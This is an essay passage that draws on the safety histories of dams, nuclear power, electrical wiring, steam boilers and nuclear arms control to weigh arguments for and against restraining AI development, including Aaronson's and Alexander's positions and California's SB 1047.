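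A record of zero deaths does not prove that the risk is zero. By the rule of three, after *n* trials without an event, we can be 95% confident that the chance per trial is below 3/*n*. If each dam-year is a trial and the chance of a fatal failure is *p* per dam-year, the chance of getting through *n* dam-years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

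England alone has 2,042 registered dams, according to HR Wallingford's *Breach in Toddbrook reservoir*. Taking 2,000 dams over the 80 years from 1931 to 2010 gives 160,000 dam-years. The upper limit on the rate of fatal failures is therefore 3/160,000, or about one per 53,000 dam-years, which is one every 27 years among 2,000 dams. This calculation treats each dam-year as an independent trial, but one storm can break many dams, so the evidence is weaker than 160,000 dam-years suggests.

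Before the law, there was one fatal disaster every nine years. The rate clearly improved, but much of the improvement came before 1930. Eleven of the 14 disasters and 401 of the 427 deaths happened by 1875. Over the next 50 years there were three disasters and 26 deaths, with none from 1876 to 1909, even though there was no reservoir law yet. If the rate had stayed the same from 1876 to 2010, leaving out 1926–1930, the chance that all three disasters would fall in the first 50 of those 130 years is (50/130)³, or about 6%. Even this figure overstates the evidence for the law, because Parliament acted in response to the disasters of 1925, and a better year is likely to follow an unusually bad one.

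British dams had also grown older. Charles and colleagues give construction dates for ten of the fatal disasters, and in six of those the dam was no more than five years old. A country that has mostly stopped building large reservoirs has few dams in their early, most dangerous years. Still, many British dams date from the nineteenth century and lack modern protection against internal erosion, so they have needed inspection and repair. Reservoir engineers told a trade magazine in 2002 that up to four dams a year could be at risk of bursting. In 2019 more than 1,500 people had to leave Whaley Bridge when the Toddbrook dam was damaged, according to Aberystwyth University's *Dam disasters of the 1920s made reservoirs safer*.

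Inspection probably prevented some deaths, but no one can tell from the record how many. A law also does not guarantee that owners do the required safety work, and Natural Resources Wales' *Reservoir safety in Wales 2023-2025* calls compliance poor. The law also left gaps. According to the British Dam Society's *Small Raised Reservoirs* (2013), Parliament based the size threshold in the 1930 act on one of the reservoirs that had failed in 1925, without regard to how many people lived below a dam.

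### How many deaths, how often

In a single failure rate, a burst farm pond counts the same as the flood at Johnstown. An F–N curve distinguishes them by plotting the expected number of accidents per year, *F*, that kill at least *N* people, for each value of *N*. In 2003 the Australian National Committee on Large Dams published a limit of this kind for existing dams. It allows a yearly chance of one in 1,000 of killing at least one person, one in 10,000 of killing at least ten and one in 100,000 of killing at least 100. The limit stays at one in 100,000 for higher death tolls.

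Suppose a flood has one chance in 50,000 a year of destroying a certain dam and killing 150 people, and a leak has one chance in 20,000 a year of destroying it and killing 20. Both accidents kill at least 20 people, so *F* at 20 deaths is the sum of the two chances, 7 in 100,000, which is above the limit of 5 in 100,000. Only the flood kills more than 20, so *F* at 150 deaths is 2 in 100,000, twice the limit. The owner would have to strengthen the dam or reduce the number of people in danger, for example with better warnings.

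A dam with the average American failure rate of 0.00048 would exceed the limit if its failure would kill three people. An owner cannot prove from experience that a dam meets the strictest part of the limit, because by the rule of three that would take 300,000 failure-free years at dams of the same kind. Engineers instead estimate the chance of each step that could lead to a failure and combine the results. This calculation can be wrong if they miss a step, and at Edenville they missed the one that led to the failure.

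### Dams as a yardstick for reactors

Nuclear engineers faced this difficulty in the 1970s, when large reactors had been running for only a few years. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which Norman Rasmussen directed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calculated that a given reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years. It also calculated that, with 100 reactors, an accident that quickly killed at least 100 people would happen about once in 100,000 years. The study's summary plotted these results on F–N curves next to dam failures, air crashes, fires and explosions, and the curve for reactors lay far below the others.

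Dams were a useful comparison for reactors because a dam failure could kill people on a scale that the public associated with nuclear accidents. In *Estimates of the Risks Associated with Dam Failure* (1974), Ayyaswamy and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated that the failure of some Californian dams could kill tens of thousands of people, and in the worst cases over 100,000. The argument was that if the public accepted such dams, it had no good reason to reject reactors.

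Most people who live below a dam have never seen an estimate of the danger, so their silence is weak evidence that they accept it. Someone who trusted both sets of numbers could have concluded that dams needed stricter control, and the near-collapse of the Lower San Fernando Dam in 1971 supported that conclusion.

The two curves were also based on different evidence. Dam failures at Johnstown, St. Francis and Buffalo Creek had each killed more than 100 Americans, so that part of the dam curve had some historical basis. The reactor curve was calculated. The study cited about 200 reactor-years of commercial operation without a melted core, which by the rule of three shows only that the chance of one was below 1.5% a year, a limit 300 times as high as the study's estimate. A review led by the physicist Harold Lewis found in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the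 commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident killed nobody outright, so it did not refute the estimate of deaths, but it showed that core damage was more likely than many people had believed.

### Deaths per terawatt-hour

Analysts usually compare energy sources by deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity. A large nuclear reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours a year. Hannah Ritchie's widely cited figures for Our World in Data are 24.6 deaths for coal, 2.8 for gas, 1.3 for hydropower, 0.04 for wind and 0.03 for nuclear power. They cover accidents and air pollution, and nearly all the deaths from coal are due to pollution. Researchers estimate those deaths from the health of whole populations because death certificates don't attribute individual deaths to power stations.

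Hydropower's rate of 1.3 deaths per terawatt-hour depends almost entirely on the 1975 Banqiao dam disaster in China. Ritchie counts 171,000 deaths there and puts the rate at 0.04 without them. The difference between the two rates implies a total of about 136,000 terawatt-hours, which can be used to recalculate the rate with 26,000 deaths, the lowest of the common estimates.

| Deaths counted at Banqiao | Hydropower deaths per terawatt-hour |
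|---|---|
| None | 0.04 |
| 26,000 | 0.23 |
| 171,000 | 1.3 |

Per unit of energy, hydropower is about 40 times as deadly as nuclear power using the high estimate of Banqiao's death toll, about eight times as deadly using the low estimate, and nearly equal if Banqiao is excluded. Excluding the disaster would be wrong, since large dams can clearly cause such floods. But Banqiao's main purpose was flood control, so it is debatable how many of the deaths should be attributed to electricity generation.

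The figure for nuclear power is less sensitive. It already includes Chernobyl and Fukushima, and adding the about 4,000 cancer deaths that UN agencies projected among the people most exposed at Chernobyl would roughly double it. Coal would still be several hundred times as deadly per unit of energy. Coal therefore ranks as deadlier than nuclear power under most reasonable estimates, but the order of hydropower and nuclear power depends on which estimates are used.

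An average of this kind can also understate a danger that has not yet led to a disaster. Hydropower's recent record would have looked far better just before the Henan dams failed in August 1975 than it did a month later, even though the dams were already at risk of failing.

### Coal and the cost of restraint

These figures support a strong argument against restraining nuclear power. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. If a coal plant produced that electricity instead, about 190 people would be expected to die each year. A hundred such reactors replacing coal would prevent about 19,000 deaths a year, far more than they would cause even if one of them killed 4,000 people every year.

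The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used this history to argue against restraining AI in February 2023, while he was working on safety at OpenAI. In *Should GPT exist?*, he recalls that opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s felt sure they were saving the world. He argues that by heavily regulating the industry and raising its costs, they made the world more dependent on fossil fuels and helped cause climate change. He calls their certainty "as misplaced as it's possible to be." *Safe Stasis Fallacy* discusses a similar argument by Lewis Anslow, who says people wrongly assume that freezing a technology freezes everything else. Demand for electricity kept growing, so limiting nuclear power led to more use of coal.

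The argument holds only if opposition and regulation caused the decline of nuclear power, which is only partly true. American utilities had begun canceling reactors before Three Mile Island, as growth in demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. In an essay quoted by Gruber (2026), Jim Prosser blames the disasters themselves and says that two decades of talking over the public had left the industry without the public's trust. On his account, an industry that wants to avoid harsh restraint should prevent its first disaster and be open with people beforehand, which is close to what advocates of early rules for AI want.

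The argument also requires that coal replaced the missing reactors. If gas had replaced them, the toll would be about 22 deaths a year per reactor instead of 190. Nuclear power's low death rate comes from reactors that operated under strict rules, so it is not evidence that looser rules would have been equally safe. There is a good case that the rules became too expensive for the safety they added, at least where coal filled the gap. Because most countries licensed reactors rather than banning them, the history is a warning about how licensing can grow.

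For AI, the argument also needs a counterpart to coal, a large and continuing harm that AI would remove and restraint would prolong. Disease is the most plausible candidate, but the lives that faster AI would save are a forecast, whereas researchers can count reactors and estimate the deaths from coal. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* instead cites disinformation and pressure on jobs, which would continue even if AI progress stopped, without the productivity gains that might pay for remedies. These are mostly harms of AI itself, so they support the argument less than coal does. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* treats the choice as one between risks, leaves open which is greater, and doesn't conclude that AI should speed up.

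Aaronson wrote that if global warming turned out to prevent an ice age, the activists would have saved civilization after all. He used the example to explain his distrust of confident predictions in either direction. He noted that ChatGPT had killed nobody and proposed to wait for evidence of real harm. Families have since sued AI companies over suicides that they blame on chatbots. By 2025 he had changed his mind about policy. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book of that name, he still doubted their prediction that advanced AI would kill everyone, but he wanted governments to be more cautious and wished he had reached that view earlier.

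### Bets that nobody can repeat

The essayist Scott Alexander replied to Aaronson's first post in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023). He agreed that opposition to nuclear power had done great harm, and that societies are right to accept most new technologies even though some turn out badly. But he objected that this reasoning works only if people survive their mistakes.

He borrowed the point from a rule for gamblers that John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, published in 1956. If a bet has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and otherwise loses it, a gambler who bets everything each time multiplies their expected wealth by 1.2 per round, to about six times the original sum after ten rounds. But that average comes entirely from the 0.6% chance of winning all ten rounds and holding 1,024 times the original sum, because a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing.

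Kelly's rule instead maximizes the long-run rate of growth. If the gambler bets a fraction *f* of their wealth, the average growth per round is 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*), which is highest at *f* = 0.2. Wealth then grows by about 2% per round, and a loss always leaves something to bet with. As *f* approaches 1, the second term falls without limit, so the rule forbids betting everything, however good the odds. Alexander compares developing a technology that could destroy the world to making such a bet.

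Deaths per terawatt-hour are an average over thousands of plants and many years. A society that loses a reactor can keep the benefits of the others and improve the next design. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* makes the same distinction about money. An index fund can rely on the average return because it holds many shares at once, while someone who can place only one bet gets a single result. Humanity is like the single bettor when it risks extinction, because it cannot spread that risk over many civilizations.

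Kelly's formula does not settle the question, because it suits a gambler who cares about long-run growth or values each doubling of wealth equally. Someone who valued every extra dollar the same would bet everything each time. The better version of Alexander's argument does not use the formula. If extinction would destroy everything people value now and later, even a small chance of it can outweigh large benefits, and people who wait can still build the technology afterwards.

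Not building advanced AI also carries risk, because nuclear war or an engineered disease could end civilization. Suppose those dangers carry a 5% risk over the next century, and advanced AI would cut it to 1%. Building AI would then reduce the total risk only if AI itself added less than 4 percentage points. Delaying AI to lower its own risk from 10% to 2% would be worthwhile unless the other dangers grew by more than 8 points in the meantime. Developers can also build AI in stages, testing each model before they build a stronger one, but this helps only if a dangerous model shows warning signs before it can do irreversible harm.

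Whether to go ahead therefore depends largely on how likely such harm is. Aaronson wrote in 2023 that he might accept up to a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in return for answers to humanity's greatest questions. A dam at the Australian limit for failures that kill 100 or more people would take about 2,000 years to reach a 2% chance of such a failure, and it would threaten one valley. If the chance of existential catastrophe were one in a billion, however, the nuclear precedent would be a good reason to go ahead.

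Opponents of nuclear power also feared for the whole world, so strong fear is not enough to distinguish AI from reactors. The absence of a global catastrophe from AI so far is also weak evidence that AI is safe. ChatGPT appeared four years ago, and with each year counted as one trial, the exact form of the rule of three, 1 − 0.05^(1/4), gives an upper limit of 53% a year for the chance of such a catastrophe. This calculation assumes that the models have not changed since 2022, and it is subject to survivorship bias because only survivors could make it.

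## How electricity and steam boilers were made safer

Governments tried early on to control the most dangerous parts of electricity, though often badly, and insurers and engineers did much of the rest. Steam boilers had gone through a similar process several decades earlier. People who oppose restraint sometimes say that society simply let electricity spread. The Spectator Australia's narrower claim, that no industrial country regulated electricity as a single technology, is easier to defend.

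### Overhead wires in New York

New York's first electric street lights, installed from 1880, were arc lamps, in which current jumps a gap between two carbon rods. They needed thousands of volts, and most lighting companies hung their wires from poles because burying them cost more. Judge Patterson noted in a ruling on New York's lighting laws that an 1879 statute let companies put up wires only with the city's consent and under its regulations. In 1884 the state legislature ordered large cities to have all electric wires underground by November 1885. This proved impossible, so laws of 1885 and 1887 created a board to get underground conduits built and then give owners 90 days to move their wires.

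The companies fought the laws in court. According to the City University of New York, businessmen such as Jay Gould of the telegraph company Western Union won an injunction whenever the city tried to have the wires buried. In April 1889 a federal court upheld the laws in *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Mayor of the City of New York*, ruling that a state could regulate wires for public safety even if they carried interstate messages. The court made an exception for wires on the elevated railways until a higher court could decide.

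In *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison* (October 1889), the electrical engineer Harold Brown counted 10 deaths from electric lighting across the country in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888. He relied on newspapers and correspondents, and thought he had found little more than half of the deaths. He was also campaigning against one type of current, so his figures may be unreliable. When he blamed 30 deaths on equipment made by George Westinghouse's company, a trade magazine investigated and could attribute at most two of them to that equipment.

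On October 9, 1889, after several deaths in the city, the board told companies to stop using overhead lighting wires until its expert had certified them as safe. Two days later John Feeks, a Western Union lineman, touched a telegraph wire in contact with a high-voltage line. He died above a lunchtime crowd, and his body hung burning in the wires for most of an hour. The mayor then ordered all badly insulated lighting wires removed, and on October 14 more than 1,000 lights went dark (Jonnes 2004, *New York City's First Blackout*).

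The companies obtained an order that stopped the city from removing wires without giving them notice and time for repairs. They said the board had refused them permits to fix the insulation. On appeal, Van Brunt answered in *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant* that they could have asked a court to compel the board to issue the permits, but had not tried. He held that officials could remove a deadly wire at once, because "human life is more sacred than the forms of legal procedure." The city resumed cutting down wires in December. Many streets stayed dark for the rest of the winter because the city had built too few conduits.

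New York therefore had a law against overhead wires five years before Feeks died, but the city lacked the conduits and the means to overcome the companies' resistance, much as Congress passed a dam inspection act in 1972 and then failed to fund it properly. The deaths of 1889 mainly led the city to enforce the existing law more strictly.

### Safety as a sales argument

Thomas Edison's company sold direct current, which flows one way, at 110 to 220 volts. Its rival Westinghouse sold alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. A transformer can change the voltage of alternating current, so Westinghouse could send it through the streets at 1,000 volts and reduce it to 50 before it entered a house.

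In November 1889 Edison, in *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, cited nearly 100 deaths and wrote that he would like to prohibit alternating current entirely. He proposed limiting direct current to 600 or 700 volts. He argued that burying high-voltage wires would only move the deaths into manholes, shops and houses, because no insulation lasted. Bryce, the editor of the magazine that published the article, had asked for it three days after Feeks's death. His telegram urged Edison to be quick, since the public would probably have forgotten much of what had happened by the following issue.

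Brown had been making a similar case since 1888. He demanded a 300-volt limit on alternating current and used the current to kill dogs in public, then calves and a horse at Edison's laboratory. Westinghouse replied in a paid notice, *Letter from Westinghouse Electric Co, George Westinghouse, Jr. to New York Post* (December 1888). He said that Brown had placed the electrodes to send as much current as possible through the brain and spine, which no ordinary accident would do, and that Brown was working in the interest and pay of Edison's company. As a motive, he said that Edison's company had sold central-station equipment for 44,000 lights in a year, while his own company had received orders for 48,000 in October alone.

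In *Letter from Harold P Brown to New York Times*, Brown denied ever having worked for Edison. The following August, a newspaper published letters stolen from his office, which the Edison archive files under *Letter from Edison Electric Light Co, Frank Seymour Hastings*. In them, Brown asked Edison for $5,000 to buy Westinghouse generators for New York's first electric executions, one of which he would also use in a public efficiency test. He promised this would let him shut off overhead alternating current across the state and "head off investors." Edison had already sent him a testimonial to help persuade Scranton, Pennsylvania, to adopt the 300-volt limit.

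Edison's warning about alternating current was partly right, despite the commercial motive behind it. Later research found that alternating current at household frequencies disturbs the heart at lower strengths than direct current does. But Brown's own list of victims includes people killed by the pulsating direct current of arc lamps, and high voltage on badly insulated wires was deadly with either type.

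Officials took the proposed limits seriously. The president of the city's Board of Health favored limiting the current and inspecting the equipment, according to the New York Sun's *Edison Predicted It*, and Brown reported in November 1889 that the Health Department had recommended a maximum of 260 volts for alternating current. Such a limit would have been very expensive. Delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes proportionally more current, and the power lost in a wire rises with the square of the current. Keeping the same percentage loss over the same distance at 260 volts instead of 1,000 would therefore have taken (1,000/260)², or about 15 times, as much copper.

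Edison dismissed the extra copper as a question "simply of investment," which was true in the compact districts his own stations served. But a strict limit would have made it impractical to carry power from a distant waterfall, as engineers began doing at Niagara Falls in the 1890s. Edison was the most famous expert in the field, yet following his advice would have meant banning the system that the whole world now uses. New York did not adopt the limit. The gas companies, which were losing customers to electric light, had also hoped to gain from the scare, and Otago Daily Times' *Electric Lighting* (1890) quoted a report that they were "elated."

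### Insurers, codes and inspectors

Fire insurers had a simpler interest than Edison or Westinghouse, because they paid for burned buildings whichever current had caused the fire. *Telegraphs Part 3*, in Scientific American Supplement, quotes a visitor who on one short trip came across seven cases of fallen lighting wires touching other lines and causing fires or other damage. New York's fire insurers published rules for electrical installations in 1881. Owners who followed the rules paid less for insurance, which gave them a reason to comply before any legislature adopted them.

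Insurers also needed to know which products were safe. William Merrill, an engineer who had inspected wiring for them at the 1893 Chicago world's fair, opened a testing laboratory the next year with their support. It became Underwriters Laboratories. By 1898 it was publishing a list of approved fittings, and manufacturers wanted their products listed because inspectors and insurers could then accept a switch or socket without testing it themselves.

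By 1895 the United States had five competing sets of wiring rules. Engineers, insurers, architects and others merged them into the National Electrical Code of 1897. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, has revised it since 1911. The code has no legal force until a state or city adopts it. In places that adopt it, a builder usually needs a permit, and an inspector checks the wiring before the power company connects it. Many places also require electricians to have a license. Massachusetts began licensing them in 1915, but some states still leave licensing to cities.

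This arrangement protected buildings better than it protected workers. Edison observed that most of the people killed so far had worked for lighting and telegraph companies. Fire insurers lost no money when a lineman died. Electrical workers formed a national union in 1891, and from about 1911 state compensation laws made employers pay for deaths at work. A national safety code for power lines followed in the mid-1910s, about 25 years after Feeks died.

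Many of the devices that protect people at home came much later. In 1961 Charles Dalziel, an engineer at Berkeley, invented a switch that compares the current leaving a circuit with the current returning. The switch cuts the power in a fraction of a second if about five thousandths of an ampere is missing, because that current may be passing through a person. The code began to require these switches near swimming pools around 1970 and in bathrooms in 1975.

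No continuous record of deaths goes back to the 1880s, but Brown's count is a rough starting point for comparison with modern American figures.

| Year | Deaths from electric current | Electricity generated (terawatt-hours) | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1888 | 42 (Brown's count) | Under 1 | Over 42 | 0.7 |
| 1980 | About 1,100 | 2,300 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
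| 2000 | About 400 | 3,800 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

The generation figure for 1888 is an upper limit, since the whole country produced only about 6 terawatt-hours in 1902. Even if Brown counted ten times too many deaths, electricity killed at least 40 times as many people per unit generated in 1888 as in 2000. But it killed far more people in total in 1980 than in 1888, and the risk to the average American was higher, because by then nearly everyone lived and worked among electrical equipment.

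Deaths fell after 1980 while Dalziel's switches, better-insulated tools and stricter workplace rules were spreading. Emergency treatment also improved, and these totals do not show the effect of each change. They also exclude deaths in electrical fires.

### Steam boilers

Edison wanted inspectors to treat electrical pressure as they treated steam pressure. He praised boiler inspection as "a perfect system," though it was far from perfect and had taken decades to develop.

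Boilers began bursting on American steamboats in the 1810s. The federal Patent Office counted 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848, which killed more than 2,500 people. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia ran experiments for the government, bursting some boilers on purpose. It traced explosions to ordinary causes such as low water, weak metal and excessive pressure, and drafted an inspection law.

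Congress passed a weak steamboat safety law in July 1838, less than three months after the four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati and left about 150 people dead or missing. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* explains that local federal judges appointed inspectors to certify that boilers were safe. The law did not define "safe," so one inspector could approve a boiler that another would reject. The judges knew little about steamboats, and most people who did know about them had money in the business.

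The law of 1852 was far more specific. It listed the materials allowed in boilers, set maximum pressures, required a test with pressurized water and made pilots and engineers obtain licenses. Congress passed it 33 days after a fire on the racing steamboat *Henry Clay* killed at least 70 people. Senators had been debating the bill before the fire, so the disaster helped an existing draft to pass, as disasters did with several of the dam laws.

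Deaths from steamboat explosions fell in the following years, according to the historian John Burke's 1966 study of the laws. The decline is reasonable evidence that the stricter law helped, although builders were also gaining experience and some passengers were switching to railroads. Enforcement remained local and sometimes corrupt. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi with a badly patched boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, far above its limit. *Boiler Wrecks* puts the deaths at over 1,700. In 1871 Congress created a national inspection service that could update the technical rules and limit passenger numbers.

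None of these laws covered boilers in factories. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold owners an inspection and an insurance policy together. Because it had to pay if an insured boiler exploded, it had a strong reason to find faults, unlike the auditor at Brumadinho, who would not have had to pay for the damage. But insurance was voluntary, and owners of the worst boilers were probably the least likely to buy it.

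In March 1905 an old boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Investigators blamed a crack inside an overlapping seam, where an inspector could not see it. Massachusetts adopted detailed boiler rules within a few years. Other states began to write their own, and manufacturers might have to build a different boiler for each state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers therefore published a common code in 1915. It restricted the type of seam that had failed at Brockton, and states gradually made the code law.

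Boiler explosions killed a few hundred Americans a year in the early 1900s. Between 1992 and 2001, state and local inspectors reported 127 deaths from boilers and other pressure vessels, or about 13 a year, although the population had more than tripled. The code explains part of this decline, which happened even though working pressures rose. Electricity also helped, because it let factories replace their own steam engines with motors and left the largest boilers in power stations run by specialists.

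### Lessons for an AI bill

*Boiler Wrecks* argues that California's Senate Bill 1047, the AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have repeated the mistake of 1838 by leaving technical details for a state agency and an expert board to settle later. This is the least convincing part of its argument, because the successful law of 1871 also left details to an agency. The problem in 1838 was that Congress left them to scattered inspectors with no common standard.

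Its criticism of the bill's thresholds is better. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The article cites a forecast that the cost of such a training run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. From 2027 the state could have changed the computing threshold but not lowered the price threshold, so the law would have stopped covering equally powerful models as they became cheaper to train. The article compares this reliance on inputs with the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which regulated the labels on medicines but did not require makers to show that their products were safe.

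Its example of harmful regulation is Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865. The act limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote it for steam engines that weighed up to 14 tons and frightened horses, but the same rules later applied to motor cars weighing about a ton. Horse-carriage and railway interests had lobbied for strict limits. Parliament raised the speed limit to 14 miles an hour in 1896, and critics have blamed the delay for Britain's late start in the car industry.

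The article probably overstates the delay when it puts it at three decades. Karl Benz patented his motor car only in 1886, so the act held back practical cars for about ten years, and an 1878 amendment had already dropped the national requirement for a flag. The United States had no such national law, and its car industry also started later than those of France and Germany. Still, the speed limits served little purpose by the 1890s, and only Parliament could change them. The Locomotive Act and the California bill both fixed a number that technical progress would make unsuitable, too strict in one case and too lax in the other. The boiler and electrical codes avoided this problem because standing committees of engineers revised them every few years.

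### Why the gains came late

Factories were slow to benefit from electricity. The economic historian Paul David examined the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the main source for writers who now compare AI to factory electrification. Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only in the early 1920s, when manufacturing productivity began to rise much faster.

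David gives several reasons why factories were slow to benefit from electricity. Steam engines and water wheels last for decades, and owners had no reason to scrap machinery that was still profitable. Many of the first factories to electrify kept their overhead shafts and belts and turned them with one large motor. Giving each machine its own motor saved more, partly because it allowed a lighter, single-story building, but such factories had to be built first, and few engineers and architects yet knew how to design them. Electricity also had to become cheap, which required larger power stations and wider networks.

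David found that the growth of electric motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. This is a correlation across industries, and firms that bought motors may also have been improving in other ways. He wrote to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity, and American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s. His study is good evidence that a general-purpose technology can take decades to raise productivity when users must rebuild around it. It is less useful for predicting how long a technology will take if it reaches users through equipment they already own.

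High-voltage lines were killing people in New York within eight years of the first arc lamps on Broadway, more than 30 years before electricity's productivity gains. A few lighting companies and a tangle of wires were enough to cause the deaths, but the gains required thousands of factory owners to reorganize. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between economic change, which is slow, and misuse, which can happen sooner.

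### When people can learn from accidents

A live wire could kill whoever touched it and a bursting boiler could wreck a building, but the damage could not spread to another city. New York could switch off more than 1,000 lights and keep its other services running. Even after the *Sultana*, one of the worst accidents of its kind, the country could still investigate and change its rules.

The harm was also quick and usually left evidence. Feeks died within moments of touching the wire, and the body, the wire and the witnesses were all in one place. An investigator could find a cracked boiler seam, and engineers could then restrict that kind of seam everywhere. People still disagreed about causes, as Edison and Westinghouse did, but further accidents and experiments could settle these disputes within years.

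Insurers could price these losses. They covered thousands of similar buildings and boilers, which mostly failed independently, so past claims were a fair guide to future ones. No single loss was likely to bankrupt a large insurer. An insurer or inspector could also refuse one bad installation without stopping anyone else from using the technology.

The same institutions did badly when harm took longer to appear. Factories and ships wrapped their boilers and steam pipes in asbestos, which causes fatal lung disease, often 20 to 50 years after a worker first breathes it in. By 1918 some American life insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers, but asbestos was used heavily for another half century. Fire safety rules even encouraged the use of polychlorinated biphenyls, or PCBs, liquids that power companies put in many indoor transformers from the 1930s because they hardly burn. PCBs are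 long-lived, build up in animals and people, and probably cause cancer, but the United States did not ban their manufacture until the late 1970s.

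## How far nuclear weapons were restrained

Engineers and insurers made electricity safer by learning from one accident after another. Nuclear war would be too destructive to learn from in that way, so scientists and governments tried to limit the weapons in advance. They tried secrecy, international ownership, test bans, a treaty against the spread of the bomb, caps on arsenals and an unwritten rule against using it. Some of these efforts failed completely and others did better than most people expected, so the claim that the world restrained nuclear weapons is only partly true.

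### Secrecy among physicists

The physicist Leo Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and foresaw its use in explosives. By 1936, according to the research group AI Impacts, he had persuaded the British military to keep the patent secret. The secrecy became much less useful when chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938 and published the result.

Szilard, by then in New York, asked other physicists to stop publishing on whether a splitting atom releases enough neutrons to split others. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published its measurements in the spring of 1939. Within weeks, German physicists had told their government that a bomb might be possible.

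Secrecy worked better from 1940, when American journals began to hold back papers on fission. Fermi and Szilard did not publish their finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, gave up on it and came to depend on heavy water, which was scarce. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American work on fission had vanished from the journals, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

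In a 2015 study that Hatz reviews, Katja Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success, though they probably contributed to later censorship. That seems fair, since the voluntary agreement of 1939 collapsed as soon as one group refused to join. The government enforced secrecy during the war, but the Soviet Union, with help from spies, still tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States.

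### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, supplied much of the reasoning. If states could enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to prove that none of it was going into bombs, but if only the authority could enrich it, any other enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the scheme relied on transparency rather than immediate punishment, and so depended on American and Soviet cooperation.

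The financier Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. He had added swift punishment for violators and wanted to stop the great powers from vetoing it. He told delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

The two sides also disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, so the Soviets would have to admit inspectors and give up their own bomb project in return for a promise. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs destroyed before anyone set up controls, which would have required the Americans to disarm with no means of checking whether anyone else was arming. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts that the haggling lasted until the Soviet test of 1949, and that the UN dissolved its atomic energy commission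 in 1952.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, attribute the Baruch Plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political maneuvering within the United States. Better diplomacy might have saved the plan if it failed because of secrecy and Baruch's changes, but no wording would have helped if the Soviet government would never have let foreigners inspect its territory. The second explanation looks stronger, because Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb project in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Nobody can be sure, though, since the United States never offered a more generous version.

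The plan is also relevant to the argument that AI cannot have a treaty until it has its own Hiroshima. In an extract published by BlueDot Impact, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that governments take radical proposals seriously when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is in crisis. Both conditions held in 1946, less than a year after the bombing, but the plan still failed, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 22 years later. RWTH Aachen University's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* also says it is too simple to claim that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The shock helped put a plan on the agenda, but the superpowers reached agreement only once they shared an interest in it.

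### Three inspections or seven

By 1963 the superpowers were discussing a more modest measure, a ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Other disagreements remained, but this one mattered because each visit would give the inspecting side both reassurance and a chance to spy.

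Daley says that neither number came from a technical expert, and that each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept. If 70 tremors a year were ambiguous and ten of them were secret tests, inspectors who visited three at random would have a 37% chance of finding at least one test, and inspectors who visited seven would have a 68% chance. Seven visits would deter a cheat much better than three, but neither number would guarantee detection, and a government cannot use seismology to decide which chance is good enough.

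The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. The negotiators gave up on banning underground tests. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, although France and China did not sign it and tested in the open air for years afterwards. It did little to slow the development of weapons, because the signatories moved their tests underground. More than 1,400 of the roughly 2,050 nuclear tests in history took place after 1963.

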